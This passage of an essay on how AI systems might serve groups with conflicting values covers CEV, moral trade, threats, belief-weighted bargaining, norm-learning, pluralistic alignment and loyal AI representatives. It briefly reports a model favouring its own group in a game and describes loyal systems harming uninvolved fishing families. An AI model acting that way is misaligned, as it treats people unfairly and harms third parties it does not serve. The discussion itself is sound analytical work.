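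The reader also proposed leaving fanatics out. Excluding people usually makes it harder to agree on what an AI should do, and could even start a war, but fanatics may be so unpopular that excluding them is safe. Cederborg answered that this version of CEV gives extra influence to whoever is most determined to hurt others in any population, so the problem doesn't depend on any particular kind of fanatic.

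Another commenter thought the discussion was too far from real politics, arguing that powerful states will compare any deal with what they could get by force, so they would never agree to a lottery that treats everyone alike. Cederborg agreed that nobody is now likely to build this version of CEV, but argued that its flaw went unnoticed for years and that a later proposal could have a similar hidden flaw. He therefore intends his own proposal, to ignore most preferences about a person unless she approves of counting them, for any AI that acts on people's wishes about each other.

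Another option is to change the fallback, but every fallback favours somebody. If the fallback is that the AI does nothing, hostile people lose their chance in the lottery but can veto any plan. Suppose one person would rather have no AI than one that leaves heretics unpunished, and another would rather have no AI than one that punishes them. No plan can then improve on the fallback for both. In the town, the Northbankers who oppose the clinic could block it by refusing every deal that includes it.

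### Trade and threats

Bargaining looks more promising when the parties care about different things. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people will converge, but they are more hopeful about what they call moral trade. Someone who cares a lot about recycling and a neighbour who cares a lot about litter can each agree to do what the other wants, and both will think the world has improved. On a larger scale, people with ordinary ideas of a good life might take our galaxy, while utilitarians who want as much happiness as possible take the others. Each side would get nearly everything it hoped for. Advanced AI could help by finding such deals and making contracts that nobody can break.

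The Northbankers and Southbankers could make some deals of this kind. Southbank's shops could close on the holy day in return for extra water in dry summers, if the Northbankers care more about the day than about the water. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect smaller gains from deals between groups that care about the same thing and disagree about how to do it. Two religions that both want to fill the universe with worship, each of its own god, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Many long-standing enemies are in this position, since they want the same land or the same holy site.

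Trade with hostile people also raises a moral problem. The Southbankers could pay the clinic's opponents to drop their campaign, and both sides would be better off than if the campaign succeeded. But the payment would reward people for wanting their neighbours to go without, and give others a reason to claim they want the same.

The harm from threats could far outweigh the gains from trade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many of them unless Bob pays her. Whether or not Bob pays, he will probably wish Alice had never been involved. People with better values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose their resources to people who are willing.

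Even a few carried-out threats might ruin the future if bad things count for much more than good ones. Suppose 1% of all resources goes to carrying out the worst threats, and the other 99% does as much good as possible. If bad things count only as much as good ones, the total is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, a small loss. If they count 100 times as much, the total is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, which is worse than an empty universe. MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that any legal system could reliably prevent such threats and also win everyone's acceptance. They say they haven't studied the subject in depth, and that there is little public writing on it because researchers are reluctant to spread their work when merely learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely.

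Tobias Baumann (2018) proposed limiting the damage from blackmail by giving an AI a surrogate goal. The AI would come to care about preventing something harmless, such as the production of a particular useless object, as much as it cares about preventing suffering. A blackmailer could then threaten to make the object without needing to threaten anyone's welfare. The AI might still give in, but carrying out the threat would hurt nobody. The plan works only if blackmailers believe that the AI cares about the object and find it at least as easy a target as people's welfare.

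Groups may also find it easier to reach a bargain now than later. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that many people today would be content with a comfortable life for themselves and those close to them, which would cost little to provide. Once they are extremely rich, they may want ever more of something that can't be shared. People also don't yet know what they would want after long reflection, so they may be more willing now to accept a procedure that treats all sides fairly. This is an argument for settling at least some rules early, although early rules will also reflect who has power today.

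### One system, two sets of beliefs

The groups discussed so far want different things but agree on the facts. The AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell (2017) studied two parties who share one AI system and also disagree about what is likely to happen. If no other system would suit both parties better, the system must gradually favour the party whose beliefs turn out to be more accurate, as Filan (2020) explains in introducing an interview with Critch. This result surprised people who expected the system to keep giving both parties the same weight.

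Suppose Northbank thinks there is an 80% chance of a drought next summer and Southbank thinks the chance is 20%. They build one system to manage the reservoir and give each bank a weight of 0.5. Northbank cares most about results in a drought, since it expects one, and Southbank cares most about results in a wet year. Each should therefore be willing to give up influence in the case it thinks unlikely. The best plan multiplies each bank's weight by the probability it gave to whatever happens:

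| What happens | Northbank's weight | Southbank's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Drought | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or 80% of the total | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 20% of the total |
| No drought | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 20% of the total | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, or 80% of the total |

Both banks like this plan at the start. Northbank thinks it has an 80% chance of getting a weight of 0.8 and a 20% chance of getting 0.2, for an average of 0.68. Southbank expects the same average for itself. Each can expect more than half the influence only because they disagree about the odds. In effect, they have made a bet with control of the system as the stake. If a second, independent event also goes Northbank's way, and the banks gave it the same two probabilities, Northbank's weight rises to about 0.94.

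The bet may be rational when the groups make it but still be a poor way to settle a conflict. How well a group predicts has nothing to do with how much it needs water. Groups with less schooling or worse information would tend to lose influence over time, as would a group whose leaders had misled it about its enemies. People who inherit the arrangement never agreed to the bet. Permanently equal weights would prevent these shifts in influence, but both banks would reject them at the start because each would expect to do better with the bet.

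The parties could reduce the problem by sharing what they know before they reach an agreement. If both come to think the chance of a drought is 50%, nothing that happens in the coming summer will change their weights. Earlier experiments on false beliefs suggest that this would be hardest for the groups that most need it, since rivals often distrust information about each other.

### Rules without shared values

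People who disagree about religion still stop at the same traffic lights. Joel Leibo and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, want AI systems to build on this ability to live by shared rules despite disagreement. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), they describe appropriate behaviour as behaviour that fits the norms of a particular setting, which people uphold by approving of some acts and punishing others. A joke about death may suit a comedy club but be cruel at a funeral. People can learn this without a general theory of humour, and an AI system might too.

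A second paper by Leibo and colleagues (2025), *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, identifies an assumption behind much alignment research, the "axiom of rational convergence", that under ideal conditions rational people who kept talking would eventually agree on one ethics. Leibo and colleagues doubt this and think developers can do without the assumption. They would have AI systems attend to context, let communities adapt systems to their own norms, keep revising those norms, and spread authority across many centres. They worry that a single set of values for everyone would provoke resistance and weaken trust in institutions.

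This approach suits disagreements in which each group can follow its own customs separately. An AI system could close Northbank's shops on the holy day and leave Southbank's open. But the Northbankers want every shop in town to close, so letting each bank follow its own custom gives Southbank what it wants and Northbank only half of what it wants. The rule may still be the best available, because it treats the two banks alike and each would prefer it to living under the other's customs. But it isn't neutral between them, and somebody has to decide where one community's authority ends.

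Norms can also be unjust. If the Southbankers have always sat at the back of the ferry, and passengers glare at any who sit elsewhere, then sitting at the back is appropriate in the sense that it matches what people there enforce. The stronger group usually does more of the enforcing. A system that learned norms by observing them could preserve this arrangement, much as GPT-6 Astra favoured its own group in Chen's points game after seeing everyone else do so. Leibo and colleagues want norms to keep changing, but a system that waits for people to change them doesn't help the Southbankers in the meantime.

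*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues (2024), describes three ways a language model might serve people who disagree. Suppose someone asks whether the town's shops should close on the holy day. An Overton pluralistic model would present the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable model would answer as a Northbanker or a Southbanker if asked to. A distributionally pluralistic model would give each answer as often as the population does, so in a town with 55 Northbankers and 45 Southbankers it might say yes 55% of the time.

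Their experiments and earlier work suggested that the usual training on human feedback may make models less like the population in this last respect, as one would expect of a method that rewards the highest-scoring answer. Later that year, Shangbin Feng and colleagues, including Sorensen, tested a remedy called Modular Pluralism. They linked a general model to smaller models, each trained on text from a particular community, and reported improvements on all three kinds of pluralism. Developers can add another small model when they find a community the system represents badly. But the large models most people use still seem to leave out many views. When Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2025) asked a sample of Americans whether models' answers represented their views, every model tested fell far short of covering the full range.

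This kind of pluralism is mainly a standard for answers. A chatbot can describe both views of the clinic, but a system that controls the town's budget has to either fund it or not. The distributional version would choose by lottery, which suits some decisions better than others, since nobody would want the town to open and close a clinic at random. Whoever decides which answers are reasonable also has to decide whether "the Southbankers deserve no clinic" is one of them, and a filter on hostile preferences requires the same judgment.

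### Systems loyal to one side

Each bank could instead have its own AI system that serves only the people who live there. This would avoid having to combine the banks' values, and a Southbanker might trust such a system more than one that also works for Northbank. It would also solve alignment in the narrow sense, because each system would do what its owners want. But Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that an AI perfectly aligned with one organisation can still cause harm when that organisation's goals conflict with other people's.

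A simple model of contests, based on work by the economist Gordon Tullock, shows how better systems can make a conflict more wasteful. Suppose the two systems compete for 100 units of water and can spend resources worth some of those units on lawsuits, lobbying and sabotage. If each bank's share of the water equals its share of the total spending, each system does best by spending 25. They split the water evenly, which they could have done without spending anything, and waste half its value. Now suppose the systems become so skilful that a small advantage in spending brings a larger advantage in results, so that each bank's share is proportional to the square of what it spends. Each system then spends 50, and together they waste the full value of the water, even if neither bank hates the other.

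Both systems could see this coming and agree to split the water first. If they can make contracts that neither side is able to break, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect of very advanced AI, they may avoid many fights that people would not. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes a peaceful use of loyal systems, in which AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It mainly argues that mediators such as the Habermas Machine save the organisers' time but not the participants', who still have to read, write and come back. But loyal representatives would bargain from what their owners would have without a deal, so the bank that controls the dam would still get the better deal. A representative that had learned its group's hostility would also try to make the other side lose, with more patience and skill than its owners have.

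Edelman and colleagues think AI systems would negotiate better if they recorded why people want things. If a system knew that most opponents of the Southbank clinic object to one treatment on religious grounds, it could suggest a clinic without that treatment and transport to a hospital that offers it. It would also learn that a few opponents simply want Southbank to go without a clinic, and that no redesign will satisfy them. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that richer models of people's values are still mostly theoretical. Once a system treats principled objections differently from hostile ones, people also have a reason to disguise hostility as principle.

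Deals between loyal systems can also hurt people whom neither system serves. The fishing families on both banks may have no AI of their own, and the two sides could settle their quarrel over the reservoir by drawing down the river the families depend on. This would still meet both systems' goals, because each owner would be better off than without a deal.
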